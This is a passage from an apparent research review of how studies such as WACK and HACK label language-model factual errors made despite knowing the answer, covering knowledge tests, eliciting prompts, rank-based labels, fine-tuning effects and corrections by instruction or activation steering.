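Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, among the strongest models in the study, encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of the facts despite encoding them. Thinking reduced these figures to 11% and 12%. The largest Gemma3 model has far fewer encoding failures than the smallest, but more recall failures.

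Rare facts are hard to recall even when a model has stored them. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded but 63.3% of the rare ones. Thinking raised recall by 11 percentage points for the popular facts and 20 for the rare ones.

Reverse questions cause similar trouble. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. Thinking narrowed this gap from nine points to two. In the multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and for nine they were easier. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models have stored the link in both directions but can't always produce it. But multiple choice makes it easier to pass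 without knowing the fact. In the reverse question about Paterson's band, for example, one of the three wrong options is Friends Again, which the question rules out.

GPT-5 passed all four questions for about 65% of the facts it encoded. If success in one direction were independent of success in the other, the figure would be 61% (0.829 × 0.74), so GPT-5's success on the direct questions poorly predicts its success on the reverse ones. Much of what the "all four" rule measures is the ability to answer in both directions, which goes beyond wording. An HK+ dataset doesn't need to test this ability, since a reverse question has a different answer and is arguably a different question.

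### How far to trust the profiles

With eight answers per prompt, random variation makes the gap between encoding and knowledge look larger than it is. Knowledge requires success on all four questions, so a chance failure on any of them can make it appear missing. For example, a model with a success rate of 60% on each question meets the definition of knowledge, but it will get at least five of eight answers right on all four questions only 12% of the time. Encoding requires success on only one of the two passage prompts, so a chance success on either can make it appear present. A model with a success rate of 40% on both prompts does not meet the definition of encoding, but it has a 32% chance of passing at least one of them.

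The effect on encoding seems small for the strongest models, which still encoded nearly all the facts when Calderon and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99. The estimate of what these models know is less certain. The researchers also show that eight answers are enough to estimate the share of facts with a grade above 0.5 to within about half a point on each type of prompt, but the labels of individual facts may still be unreliable.

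The high encoding rates may also be partly due to the choice of facts. Developers probably train on Wikipedia heavily, and a passage of about 100 words narrows down the possible answers. Facts from an obscure trade journal might produce different rates. The method is expensive for researchers who want to profile many models. A full profile of one frontier model costs about $500, although sampling fewer answers per question or dropping the multiple-choice questions would reduce this.

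These results support Simhi and colleagues' warning that some questions labelled HK- concern facts the model encodes. *HACK* tests knowledge with a plain question, so it would label a fact HK- if the model can produce it only after a familiar passage. Gemma3-12B, which is close in size to the models in *HACK*, encoded but did not directly recall 40% of the WikiProfile facts. Part of that figure comes from the reverse questions, so we can't use it to estimate how many HK- labels are wrong.

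### Why average scores can hide changes

Calderon and colleagues also report no significant difference between the Wikipedia wording and the everyday wording in any of 104 statistical tests, after correcting for the number of tests. The tests covered 13 models, with and without thinking, and four pairs of question types. They compared overall success rates, which can stay the same while many individual answers change, so the result may be consistent with the paraphrase tests on BERT.

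Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in two wordings, with these results:

| | Right in wording B | Wrong in wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in wording A | 600 | 100 |
| Wrong in wording A | 100 | 200 |

The model scores 70% in both wordings, so comparing the averages shows no difference. But it gets 200 facts right in only one wording, and the 100 it gets right only in wording A are the kind of case an HK+ dataset collects. The WikiProfile result therefore means that neither wording is noticeably harder overall. To find out how many facts depend on the wording, researchers would have to count the facts whose result changes between wordings, then subtract the number whose result changes when they sample the same wording again.

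*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) measured how often a model's answers to multiple-choice questions change with the prompt. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, GPT-NeoX-20B's accuracy stayed near 29% across prompts, varying by less than half a percentage point, yet the model changed its answer to 52% of the questions. The prompts differed in structure and in the order of the options, but not in the wording of the questions, so the 52% figure doesn't measure sensitivity to paraphrase. It also includes changes from one wrong answer to another, which must be common when a model is right only 29% of the time. An HK+ dataset would need only the changes between right and wrong answers.

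### Why thinking helps

It is obvious why thinking would help a model solve a mathematics problem, but less clear why it should help a model name a bassist. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, or it might help the model recall a fact it has stored.

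Models trained to think gave correct answers more consistently when they thought, which greater variety in their answers would not explain. Thinking also recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they encoded but could not recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts that they did not encode. Both results suggest that thinking helps models recall facts, though inference could also work better on well-covered topics. The Gemma3 models, which were not trained to think and did so only because the prompt told them to, became less consistent, so greater variety may explain much of their gain.

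Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the mechanism using models whose thinking can be turned on or off. They took up to 100 answers per question and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of factual questions. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, a benchmark of 1,000 difficult questions, pass@k nearly doubled in some cases.

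One experiment replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on questions from EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase only once helped less. The extra text apparently lets the model do more computation, whatever the words mean. Real thinking reached 27.9% and 56.9%, so the filler accounts for most of the gain on a single answer. Across repeated attempts, however, filler of any length did worse than real thinking, and beyond a certain length, adding more made the results worse.

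The content of the thinking also helps. Gemini-2.5-Flash wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal when thinking was off, but with thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. Gekhman and colleagues then turned thinking off and gave the model the list without the tenth king. It still answered correctly, but when given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. They call this factual priming, meaning that related facts make the right one easier to recall. The model could also have inferred the answer by continuing the list of the first nine kings.

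Priming can also mislead, since the model may invent the related facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when every fact the researchers could check in the thinking was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of the difference arises because hard questions lead to both false facts in the thinking and wrong final answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

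*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four reasoning models with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step, and concluded that by default they do not think in the way that best helps them recall facts. Further training improved their thinking for this purpose. The result of a knowledge test with thinking therefore depends on the prompt and the training, as it does without thinking. *HACK* allows only five tokens per answer, which leaves no room for thinking, so its labels apply to direct answers. Studying errors in a model that thinks would require running the knowledge test again with thinking turned on.

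### Any wording, every wording or one reference prompt?

*Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides facts into three classes. A model gets prompt-agnostic facts right in every wording of the question, prompt-sensitive facts in only some wordings, and unanswerable facts in none. Prompt-sensitive facts are hard to classify as known or unknown, so the survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) uses two boundaries. The "outward" boundary contains the facts a model gets right in every available wording, and the "parametric" boundary contains those it gets right in at least one.

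If a model knows a fact only when it answers correctly in every wording, then by definition it cannot get wrong something it knows. For example, an instruction to be accurate changed Llama's answer from "Polar bear" to "Arctic fox". If that instruction is just another wording of the question, Llama failed in one wording and so never knew the answer. Every HK+ error would be reclassified as missing knowledge for the same reason. The only way to avoid this is to exclude the prompt that elicits the error from the wordings that count, perhaps because it contains misleading text. That is reasonable for a prompt full of false examples, but harder to defend for a request to be truthful.

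If one correct answer is enough to show that a model knows a fact, lucky guesses count as knowledge, and trying more wordings produces more of them, just as drawing more samples does in SliCK. The rule also needs a limit on which prompts are allowed, because Ganesh and colleagues point to earlier evidence that a suitable prompt can make a model produce almost any statement, true or false.

Trying more wordings could draw the listed answer from a model that doesn't know it. To measure this risk, Yin and colleagues included deliberately false facts, which no model should "know". With one wording and no solved examples, Llama 2 gave the listed answer for 34.4% of the true facts in ParaRel and 1.3% of the false facts in another dataset. When any paraphrase was enough, the figures rose to 54.8% and 3.3%. An automatic search for the best prompt, which kept the meaning close to the original, raised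 them to 71.4% and 3.4%. Most of the gain on true facts therefore looks real, but false facts are a lenient check because the model often has reason to reject the listed answer. When a model guesses at a true fact, the most plausible answer may well be the right one.

Simhi and colleagues use an intermediate rule in WACK and *HACK*, counting a model as knowing an answer if it reliably gives that answer under a single reference prompt. This rule allows for HK+ errors, which a model makes despite knowing the answer, and excludes most random guesses, but the label depends on which prompt the researchers happened to choose. For example, the rules give different labels to BERT-large's answer "Madagascar" when the prompt about Adriaan Pauw uses the wording "is native to".

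| Rule | Does the model know that Pauw was born in Amsterdam? | Label for "Madagascar" |
|---|---|---|
| Any wording is enough | Yes | Error despite knowledge |
| Every wording must succeed | No | Not an error despite knowledge |
| Reliable under the reference prompt "was born in" | Yes | Error despite knowledge |
| Reliable under the reference prompt "is native to" | No | Error from ignorance |

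Even the correct answer may be a guess that none of the rules can detect, since Amsterdam is an obvious birthplace for someone with a Dutch name.

No agreed definition of knowledge would settle the matter. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compared research on language models with the standard philosophical definitions and found inconsistencies and gaps. It also surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists about which definitions they preferred. Someone building a dataset may find it more useful to ask what the labels will be used for.

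Counting the model as knowing an answer if it gets it right under any wording suits a researcher who wants to know whether an error could be repaired without new information. One success shows that the model can produce the answer, provided that false facts or some other control keep guesses in check. Kim and colleagues use this rule for their semantic illusions. Requiring a correct answer under every wording suits a company that needs to know which answers it can rely on but can't predict how customers will phrase their questions. A reference prompt suits a study of what a particular change to the prompt does, because it provides a fixed point of comparison.

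Researchers building an HK+ dataset could also borrow from the stricter rule by requiring reliable success under several neutral paraphrases in the knowledge test, and keeping instructions, personas and misleading text for the second stage. A fact that the model recalled under only one wording would no longer pass. Errors despite knowledge would still be possible, because the prompts used to elicit them would not be among the paraphrases. The dataset would be smaller and would leave out many prompt-sensitive facts, but researchers could keep those as a separate group and record which wordings worked.

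## How are errors drawn out on facts the model has shown it knows?

In the second stage, researchers take one greedy answer to each known question under a prompt meant to draw out errors. These prompts range from false examples to polite requests for accuracy, and even the mildest make models fail on several percent of the facts they know. It is harder to tell why the models fail, because the mild prompts change the format as well as the wording.

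### The prompts, from strongest to mildest

The strongest prompt puts three questions with false answers before the real one. Simhi and colleagues call this "snowballing", after the way one mistake in a text can lead a model to make more. They had ChatGPT write false answers to 20 easy questions, such as Berlin for the capital of France and helium for the element with the symbol H. A few are barely false. One gives the speed of light as 300,000 kilometres per second, the usual rounded figure. The knowledge test uses the same questions with their correct answers, so the two prompts differ only in whether the example answers are true.

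After three false examples, Llama named John F. Kennedy as the first chancellor of a united Germany, Gemma named Mary as the mother of Solomon, and Mistral answered that the stars on the United States flag are red. All three models had answered correctly after true examples.

Simhi and colleagues used the Alice-Bob prompt to test whether a model does worse when the prompt implies that a poor performance is acceptable. The prompt is a story about two students facing a general knowledge test. Alice, the smarter of the two, asks the questions, and Bob "will try his best". In the story, most students get at most three questions out of four right, two are enough to pass, and a guess is better than a blank. The text has deliberate typos, such as "acheive" and "guss", but no false answers. One correctly solved example follows the story, and then the real question.

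*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* added a prompt with a similar student theme but no typos. In it, a child says they are working on "a big school project" and asks for help with "some of the tricky parts". The researchers settled on this wording before the main experiments. They did not need to search for a prompt that worked, since many did in early trials.

The persona prompts give the persona to the user rather than the model. The user asks for help in one of ten voices, including a nervous grandmother, a bartender and an Australian who begins with "Crikey". ChatGPT wrote all ten by rewording one request to explain some "very hard questions", so the user presents the questions as difficult in every version and asks for an explanation in most.

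The truthful prompts are ten paraphrases of "Generate answers that are entirely factual and precise." One of them led Llama to answer "Arctic fox". With others, Gemma called a solid with five flat faces a pentagon instead of a pentahedron, and Mistral placed the Java Trench in the Pacific instead of the Indian Ocean.

*HACK* adds a "realistic" set of 56 prompts, but 50 of them paraphrase a single instruction, which asks a "knowledgeable assistant" for a clear, accurate answer without speculation. The other six are the instruction itself, four requests for help (including the school project) and the Alice-Bob story, including its typos. Simhi and colleagues used ten of the 56 prompts to measure how often models get known facts wrong.

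They also checked whether these prompts resemble ordinary use. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, they found similar requests, such as "Hi, can you help me with some math?" Four graduate students rated five of the prompts for neutrality, from 1 (very neutral) to 5 (very non-neutral). The prompts averaged 2.56, about halfway between "mostly neutral" and "slightly non-neutral". Jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety rules, averaged 3.60, and plain personas such as "You are a new media reporter from CNN" averaged 2.33.

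The study is small. Most prompts received about eight ratings, and only two of the five differed clearly from the jailbreaks when the researchers analysed them separately. The raters also judged only whether the wording pushed towards a particular answer. A prompt that doesn't do this can still make errors more likely, for instance by calling the question tricky.

The prompts can also be sorted by the rule Kim and colleagues use when they test whether a model can produce an answer. They allow equivalent phrasings, different instructions and different sampling settings, but no added hints or context. By this rule, a request to be truthful is another way of asking the question, while snowballing and the Alice-Bob story add context.

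### The 2024 version: labels from ranks

The first WACK paper, from April 2024, based its labels on ranks instead of written answers. The most likely next token has rank 1, the second most likely has rank 2, and so on. For a gold answer a_g, Simhi and colleagues computed

s = Rank(a_g | false examples) − Rank(a_g | true examples),

using the average rank if the answer had several tokens. If s was 0, they labelled the question "grounded". If s was 1 or more and the model had answered correctly after true examples, they labelled it "hallucination". They dropped the rest. Starting from 20,000 TriviaQA questions, they got 4,553 grounded examples and 1,451 hallucinations for Llama-2-7B.

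Using the gold answer's rank can wrongly label a question as a hallucination or as grounded. Suppose the gold answer is "Orange" and the false examples lead the model to begin with "The", as in "The colour orange". "Orange" falls from first place to second, and the question counts as a hallucination although the model's answer is right. A gold answer that stays in tenth place under both prompts counts as grounded, although the model probably writes something else.

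The same paper had an open-book variant, built from a dataset called DisentQA. Each question comes with a passage that contradicts the usual answer. One item asks how many chromosomes a human diploid cell has, and its passage gives the total as 2 instead of 46. The researchers kept a question only if the model gave the usual answer at least four times out of five without the passage. They then compared the ranks of the stored answer a_p (46) and the passage's answer a_c (2), given the question q and the passage c:

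s = Rank(a_p | q, c) − Rank(a_c | q, c).

A score of 1 or more meant "grounded", and −1 or less meant "hallucination". The model's task is to follow the passage, so a "hallucination" can be a true answer. In the chromosome example, the passage still mentions a set of 23 chromosomes from each parent, so even a careful reader might answer 46. Unlike HK+ labels, which mark false answers, these labels mark answers that conflict with the prompt.

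The balance of labels also changed with fine-tuning. In the open-book data, Llama-2-7B had 2,869 hallucinations and 1,673 grounded examples, while Goat-7B, a fine-tuned version of the same model, had 1,261 hallucinations and 3,019 grounded examples.

The open-book results show why written answers make better labels than ranks. Half of the test items were grounded by rank, but Llama-2 wrote the passage's answer without the stored one only about 8% of the time. It could rank "2" above "46" and still write neither. In the closed-book data, the two measures gave nearly the same total, 50% by rank and 49% by written answer, so labeling by rank was much less of a problem there.

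Rank-based scoring can also make a harmful remedy look successful. One form of steering raised the rank-based score on the open-book data from 50% to 81%, the best result in the comparison, but the share of correct written answers fell to 0.5%, and some outputs were a single word repeated. Later versions of WACK and *HACK* therefore check whether the text the model writes contains the gold answer.

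### One dataset from start to finish

The dataset for Llama-3.1-8B begins with 30,000 TriviaQA questions, of which 24,001 remain after the researchers remove those with long gold answers. In the knowledge test, Llama answers 15,829 correctly in all six attempts, 816 in only some and 7,356 in none. The researchers discard the 816 questions with mixed results and label the 7,356 it never answered correctly as HK-.

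The researchers then ask the model the 15,829 known questions again. Under the Alice-Bob prompt, it still answers 14,851 correctly and gets 978 (6.2%) wrong, which count as HK+. Snowballing produces 1,675 HK+ cases (10.6%), the truthful prompts 842, and the personas 767.

The number of HK- questions is 7,356 with every eliciting prompt, so the prompt determines the mix of errors. HK+ makes up 9% of labelled errors with the personas and 19% with snowballing. To train classifiers on the data, Simhi and colleagues take 1,000 examples of each label regardless of these proportions, or all of them if there are fewer.

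The table gives the share of known questions that became HK+ for each model and prompt.

| Model and dataset | Snowballing | Alice-Bob | Personas | Truthful | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, TriviaQA | 15.9% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 10.6% | 6.2% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, TriviaQA | 18.3% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Natural Questions | 23.5% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 8.2% | 7.1% |
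| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 15.7% | 13.9% | 12.6% | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, Natural Questions | 21.8% | 12.3% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 9.2% |

These figures, from about 4 to 24%, apply only to this procedure and do not estimate how often users meet such errors. The questions are short trivia that the model reliably gets right under one prompt, and the researchers chose the second prompt to see whether the model would fail. Estimating a rate for ordinary use would require a sample of real questions, asked the way people normally ask them.

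Using more prompts also draws out more errors. In *HACK*, when a model fails on a question under at least one of two settings, it fails under both 29 to 47% of the time. If each setting draws out the same number of errors, using both would find 36 to 55% more than using one.

Error yields are higher on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA for every model and prompt. This may be because more of the known facts in Natural Questions are only barely known, as its larger middle range suggests.

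### Does the wording cause the failures?

As in the arctic fox example, the Alice-Bob, school-project, persona, truthful and realistic prompts each have one solved example, while the knowledge test has three, so either the added text or the missing examples might explain a changed answer. Removing all three examples changes about one in five knowledge labels. Losing two could plausibly explain why 4 to 6% of known TriviaQA facts fail under the mild prompts, even if the wording had no effect.

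The failure rates give some support to this explanation. Gemma fails on 4.0% of the known TriviaQA questions when the prompt asks for accuracy, and on 4.2% when it describes a weak student who only has to pass. If the text caused most of the failures, these rates should differ more. The Alice-Bob story raises the failure rate above that of the realistic prompts by only 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points on TriviaQA and 1.9 to 3.3 on Natural Questions. Both kinds of prompt include one solved example, so the text probably does cause this difference.

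The same questions also tend to fail under different mild prompts. The overlap of 29 to 47% means that roughly half of one setting's errors recur in another, far more than would recur if each prompt caused failures at random. This could be because the prompts share a format, or because the model only weakly prefers the right answer to those questions, so almost any change might upset that preference. Weak preferences can't explain every error, because in *HACK* the model was highly certain of its wrong answer in 9 to 43% of HK+ errors on average, depending on the model and the measure.

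Separating wording from format would take four prompts, of which the published procedure uses two.

| | Three solved examples | One solved example |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | Used in the knowledge test | Needed as a control |
| Instruction to be truthful | Needed as a control | Used to draw out errors |

The most useful addition is a control prompt with one correct example and no other text. Under the truthful prompts, 842 of Llama's 15,829 known answers (5.3%) became wrong. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 800 became wrong under the control, including 600 of the same answers. Adding the instruction would then coincide with 242 new errors and the disappearance of 200 others. Its net effect would be 42 more errors, or 0.3% of the known facts.

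The appendices of the WACK and *HACK* papers report results for the knowledge test with two sets of three examples and with no examples, but not with one example. The WACK appendix also reports results for snowballing with five false examples instead of three, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the mild prompts' wording.

Even a neutral change to the prompt would produce some failures, because the known questions were selected for being ones the model got right under the reference prompt. On these questions, the model can only do as well or worse under any other prompt. Between few-shot settings, 2 to 4% of knowledge labels change, but this gives only a rough idea of how many failures a neutral change would produce, because it includes questions that move into or out of the middle range.

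There is better evidence that wording alone can change an answer. Simhi and colleagues tried to correct HK+ errors by adding an instruction to be "entirely factual and precise, regardless of any issues in the text". This corrected 49% of Mistral's snowballing errors on TriviaQA. A nearly synonymous instruction, to be "completely factual and accurate, irrespective of any problems in the text", corrected only 18%. The solved examples had the same format in both cases, and each figure came from 500 errors, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

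Some of the errors in the same experiment were easy to correct. The prompt in the truthful setting already asked for factual answers, yet adding the first of these instructions, which makes nearly the same request, corrected 17 to 27% of the TriviaQA errors.

### Correct answers that run out of room

A model also gets only five tokens for its answer under the eliciting prompts. If it begins "The national animal of Greenland is", the program cuts it off before "the polar bear" and labels the question HK+. The knowledge test has the same limit, so the model must have answered briefly there, but it is more likely to do so after the test's three solved examples than after the single one in the eliciting prompts. The persona prompts may make the problem worse, since most of them ask for an explanation.

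Only one of the 40 supposed errors checked by hand was essentially correct, so the limit probably doesn't explain most HK+ labels in these base models, which were not trained to follow instructions. It could still affect comparisons between prompts whose yields differ by a percentage point.

A simple check would be to let the models write 30 or 40 tokens under both the reference and eliciting prompts, count an error only if the output gives a different final answer, and report unfinished answers and refusals separately. If the difference between the personas and the truthful prompts then disappeared, part of it must have come from longer answers.

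### Do false examples reveal a lapse or teach a pattern?

Snowballing avoids the change in the number of examples, since both prompts have three. But a base model is trained to continue text, and in a quiz where every answer so far has been wrong, another wrong answer is a sensible continuation. The answer "John F. Kennedy" seems to continue the pattern of earlier wrong answers, such as Jane Austen as the author of *Romeo and Juliet*, more than it reflects a mistake about German history. If the model is following the pattern, its error is weak evidence of how reliably it recalls the fact.

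However, three false examples change only 11 to 18% of the known answers on TriviaQA and 16 to 24% on Natural Questions, so the models usually don't copy the pattern. Simhi and colleagues also reply that mild prompts produce HK+ errors without any false information, so flawed prompts can't be the only cause.

The reply shows that such errors don't require false examples. It doesn't establish whether snowballing produces the same kind of error, and the difference between one and three solved examples further weakens the reply. The yields on Natural Questions suggest there may be two kinds. Llama has the highest yield under all four mild settings, followed by Mistral and then Gemma, but the order is reversed under snowballing. A model's sensitivity to false examples may therefore be separate from its sensitivity to other changes, though three models are too few to establish this. However, probes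 trained on snowballing errors can detect some errors from milder prompts, which suggests that the two share a component.

Researchers could test for imitation more directly by keeping the false examples but telling the model that those answers are mistakes and that the next one should be correct. The instruction about "issues in the text" comes close to this. It corrected about half of Mistral's snowballing errors, but only 9% of Gemma's and 17% of Llama's on TriviaQA. Mistral's result is consistent with a model that imitated the false examples until the prompt ruled that out. Gemma's and Llama's errors may have been real lapses, or the instruction may have been too vague to override three clear examples.

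The mild prompts seem better for a dataset of everyday errors, even though they produce fewer examples. Snowballing suits a study of what happens when a conversation already contains mistakes. A model's written thinking can create a similar situation. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman et al.) found that final answers were more often wrong when the thinking contained a false fact.

### Errors that come from further training

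Changing a model's parameters while keeping the questions the same can also produce errors on facts it knows. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They used SliCK to find facts that the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B knew very well and facts it didn't know at all. They then trained it on 8,000 of each and tested it on other facts it had known very well, which were not in the training data.

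In the first one or two passes through the training data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it went on to learn the new facts, this fell to 78%. A copy trained only on facts the model already knew stayed near 96%. This control, which the mild prompts lack, shows that the drop came from the new facts and not from question-and-answer training by itself. The same pattern appeared in a larger Qwen model and in Llama-3.1-8B.

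To find out why, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the locations of invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Learning a million facts about places with realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while learning as many about places with random codes lowered it by at most 4. The model learned the new facts fully in both cases, so their number alone doesn't explain the forgetting.

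Their explanation treats the model's memory as a store that links a vector for each subject, k, to a vector for its answer, u. When the model learns a new fact with answer a, the score of any answer y to an older question changes by approximately

η ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩.

Here η is the learning rate (the size of each training step), ū is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets measure how much two vectors point the same way. The last factor is large when the two subjects have similar internal representations. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes the model towards placing Milan in Greece, while learning a fact about a random code has little effect on where it places Milan.

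Realistic training data lowered accuracy less. After training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses, the model's accuracy on held-out facts was 7.4 points below the best score in any of the runs. This was only about 2.5 points below its starting level, because training had at first improved it.

These errors can't be classed as HK+ without another knowledge test, because training has changed the model since the first one. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the facts may still be stored but harder to recall. Repeating the test after training would show which facts the model can still produce. A company that fine-tunes Llama would also need to repeat the test before using an existing HK+ dataset, because the labels describe the model before fine-tuning.

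### Instruction-tuned and more recent models

The original procedure also produces errors in instruction-tuned models. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* applied the school-project and Alice-Bob prompts to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. Gemma made few errors, but most of the other models made more than 1,000 errors on at most 20,000 known questions, or over 5%. The larger Gemma-2-27B also made such errors.

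*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) changes the task instead of the wording. For each item in its Scientist QA set, the model chooses between two candidates. It also answers two simpler closed-book questions, one about a fact that rules out the wrong candidate and one about a fact that fits the right one. A configuration of Anthropic's Claude, which the paper calls Claude-low, answered both simpler questions correctly for 76% of the items. It still chose the wrong candidate on 19% of those items, and those mistakes made up 61% of all its errors.

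Knowing the facts did help, since the same figures imply that Claude-low chose wrongly on about 40% of the items where it missed at least one of the simpler questions. But the failures despite knowledge are not quite HK+ errors. An HK+ question has the same gold answer in both stages, whereas here the model has to combine two facts to reach a third answer, and it may recall both but compare them wrongly. This method suits strong models, which may rarely fail on a fact when asked for it directly.

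*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) studies errors that Qwen and Llama models make without a prompt designed to elicit them. It measures the probability of the correct answer as the model begins to respond, adding together the probabilities of the different ways to express that answer. In 16 to 47% of the instruction-tuned models' errors, the correct answer had substantial probability, and this share rose with model size across models from 0.8 to 72 billion parameters.

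In an invented example of how this can happen, a model gives "Polar bear" a probability of 25%, "The polar bear" 20% and "Arctic fox" 30%. The right answer has 45% in total, but greedy decoding picks "Arctic fox" because that 45% is split between two forms. In the study, the probability was similarly spread out when the model made errors and concentrated on one form when it answered correctly.

This could also explain why the number of solved examples matters, since examples show the model what form an answer should take. With three examples, the model might put nearly all its probability for the right animal on "Polar bear". With only one, it might split that probability among several forms, so that the fox becomes the most likely single answer. Researchers could test this by measuring the probabilities for the same known questions with one example and with three, without adding any instruction.

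## How can the labels be checked?

The labels can't be checked directly because a model's parameters contain no list of the facts it knows. Gekhman and colleagues say this lack of a ground truth makes methods like SliCK hard to evaluate. Researchers instead predict how known and unknown facts should differ in a further test, then run that test on both groups. For example, a correction that adds no information should fix HK+ errors more easily than HK- errors. The results mostly match the predictions, but some would match even if the labels reflected something weaker than knowledge.

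### Correcting errors with an instruction

In WACK, Simhi and colleagues tested their added instruction to be factual on both HK- and HK+ errors. They used 500 random errors of each kind for every combination of model, dataset and eliciting prompt.

The instruction corrected 9 to 51% of the HK+ errors but only 0.8 to 3.2% of the HK- errors. The near-synonym that did much worse on Mistral's snowballing errors also corrected more of the HK+ errors (7.8 to 26.2%) than of the HK- errors (0.6 to 3.4%), so the wording changed only the size of the gap.

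Simhi and colleagues attribute the few corrected HK- errors to wrong labels. Some of the corrections may also be lucky guesses, since a model that doesn't know the answer may give a different one when the prompt changes.

### Correcting errors by steering

An instruction changes the text that the model reads, and a small change in wording can alter an answer for many reasons. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues left the prompt alone and steered the model's activations instead. They averaged the activations for correct answers and for hallucinations, taken at the last token of each answer, and added the difference while the model answered new questions:

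E′_v = E_v + α(F_v − H_v)

- E_v is the activation for the current question, and E′_v is the activation after steering.
- F_v is the average activation for correct answers.
- H_v is the average activation for hallucinations.
- α sets the strength of the push, here 5.

They applied this to the 48 attention heads (the parts of a model that pass information between tokens) whose activations best separated correct answers from hallucinations. They used up to 1,000 examples of each label, with 70% for computing the vectors, 10% for choosing the settings and 20% for the test. A vector averaged over hundreds of other questions can't contain the answer to a question about Greenland's national animal, so any correct answer it brings out should come from the model.

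The table gives the range over models and eliciting prompts, with the average in brackets.

| Correction | HK+ errors corrected | HK- errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, first wording | 9.0–51.0% (25%) | 0.8–3.2% (2%) |
| Instruction, second wording | 7.8–26.2% (18%) | 0.6–3.4% (2%) |
| Steering, TriviaQA | 13.4–21.2% (17%) | 4.7–7.5% (6%) |
| Steering, Natural Questions | 7.3–23.2% (15%) | 2.2–6.9% (5%) |

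On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13 to 21% of HK+ errors and 5 to 7% of HK- errors. The difference is less certain for Gemma on Natural Questions. With the Alice-Bob prompt, steering corrected 7.3% of its HK+ errors and 4.9% of its HK- errors, or about ten errors compared with seven in a test set of 142.

The percentages also depend on the steering strength, α. In a trial with Llama on Natural Questions, doubling α raised the share of corrected HK+ errors from 13 to 29%, but it also made more of the correct answers wrong. Adding the vector to the residual stream, the main channel between the model's layers, left no correct answers. Simhi and colleagues chose the setting that did the least damage to correct answers, so 13 to 21% is not an estimate of how many HK+ errors steering could fix. No setting in this trial corrected more than 4% of the HK- errors, even though some corrected about 30%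 of the HK+ errors. This is good evidence for the labels, although the trial had only about 84 examples of each kind.

Simhi and colleagues computed one vector from HK+ errors and another from HK- errors, and used each on its own group. This gives each group a vector suited to it, but part of the gap between the groups could come from a poorer vector for HK- errors. Applying both vectors to both groups would test this.

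### How much of the gap comes from selection?

HK+ questions are in the dataset because the model has already answered them correctly under one prompt, so showing that it can also answer them correctly under another partly repeats the selection. In the extreme case, researchers could "correct" the errors by going back to the reference prompt. With greedy decoding, this would fix all HK+ errors and no HK- errors, purely because of how the researchers chose the questions. Adding an instruction to be factual is a more independent test, but not a fully independent one.

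Steering differs more from the original selection method because it leaves the prompt's wording unchanged. But the gold answer to an HK+ question was the model's first choice under a slightly different prompt, so it probably still ranks near the top. A small amount of steering could make it the first choice again, whether it was a stored fact or a firm guess.

Kim and colleagues face the same objection, because they define confabulations as errors that no rewording corrects. They applied 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The seven methods that use uncertainty estimates corrected an average of 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected and 3.9% of the confabulations. Kim and colleagues reply that these methods were given only the original question, not the paraphrases used for labelling. They add that the gap also appears with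 methods that change the decoding or use the model's activations instead of rewording the question.

The reply shows that the methods did not succeed by reusing the prompts that produced the labels, and that the labels help predict which errors can be fixed with little effort. The selection remains, however, because a semantic illusion is by definition a question that a small change can lead the model to answer correctly.

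Another of their results suggests that the two groups differ in more than what the model knows. Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of confabulations, a smaller share than of semantic illusions, even though they should help most when the model lacks a fact. Kim and colleagues suspect that the added material often did not contain the missing fact. The questions that led to confabulations may also be harder, with more obscure subjects or more doubtful gold answers.

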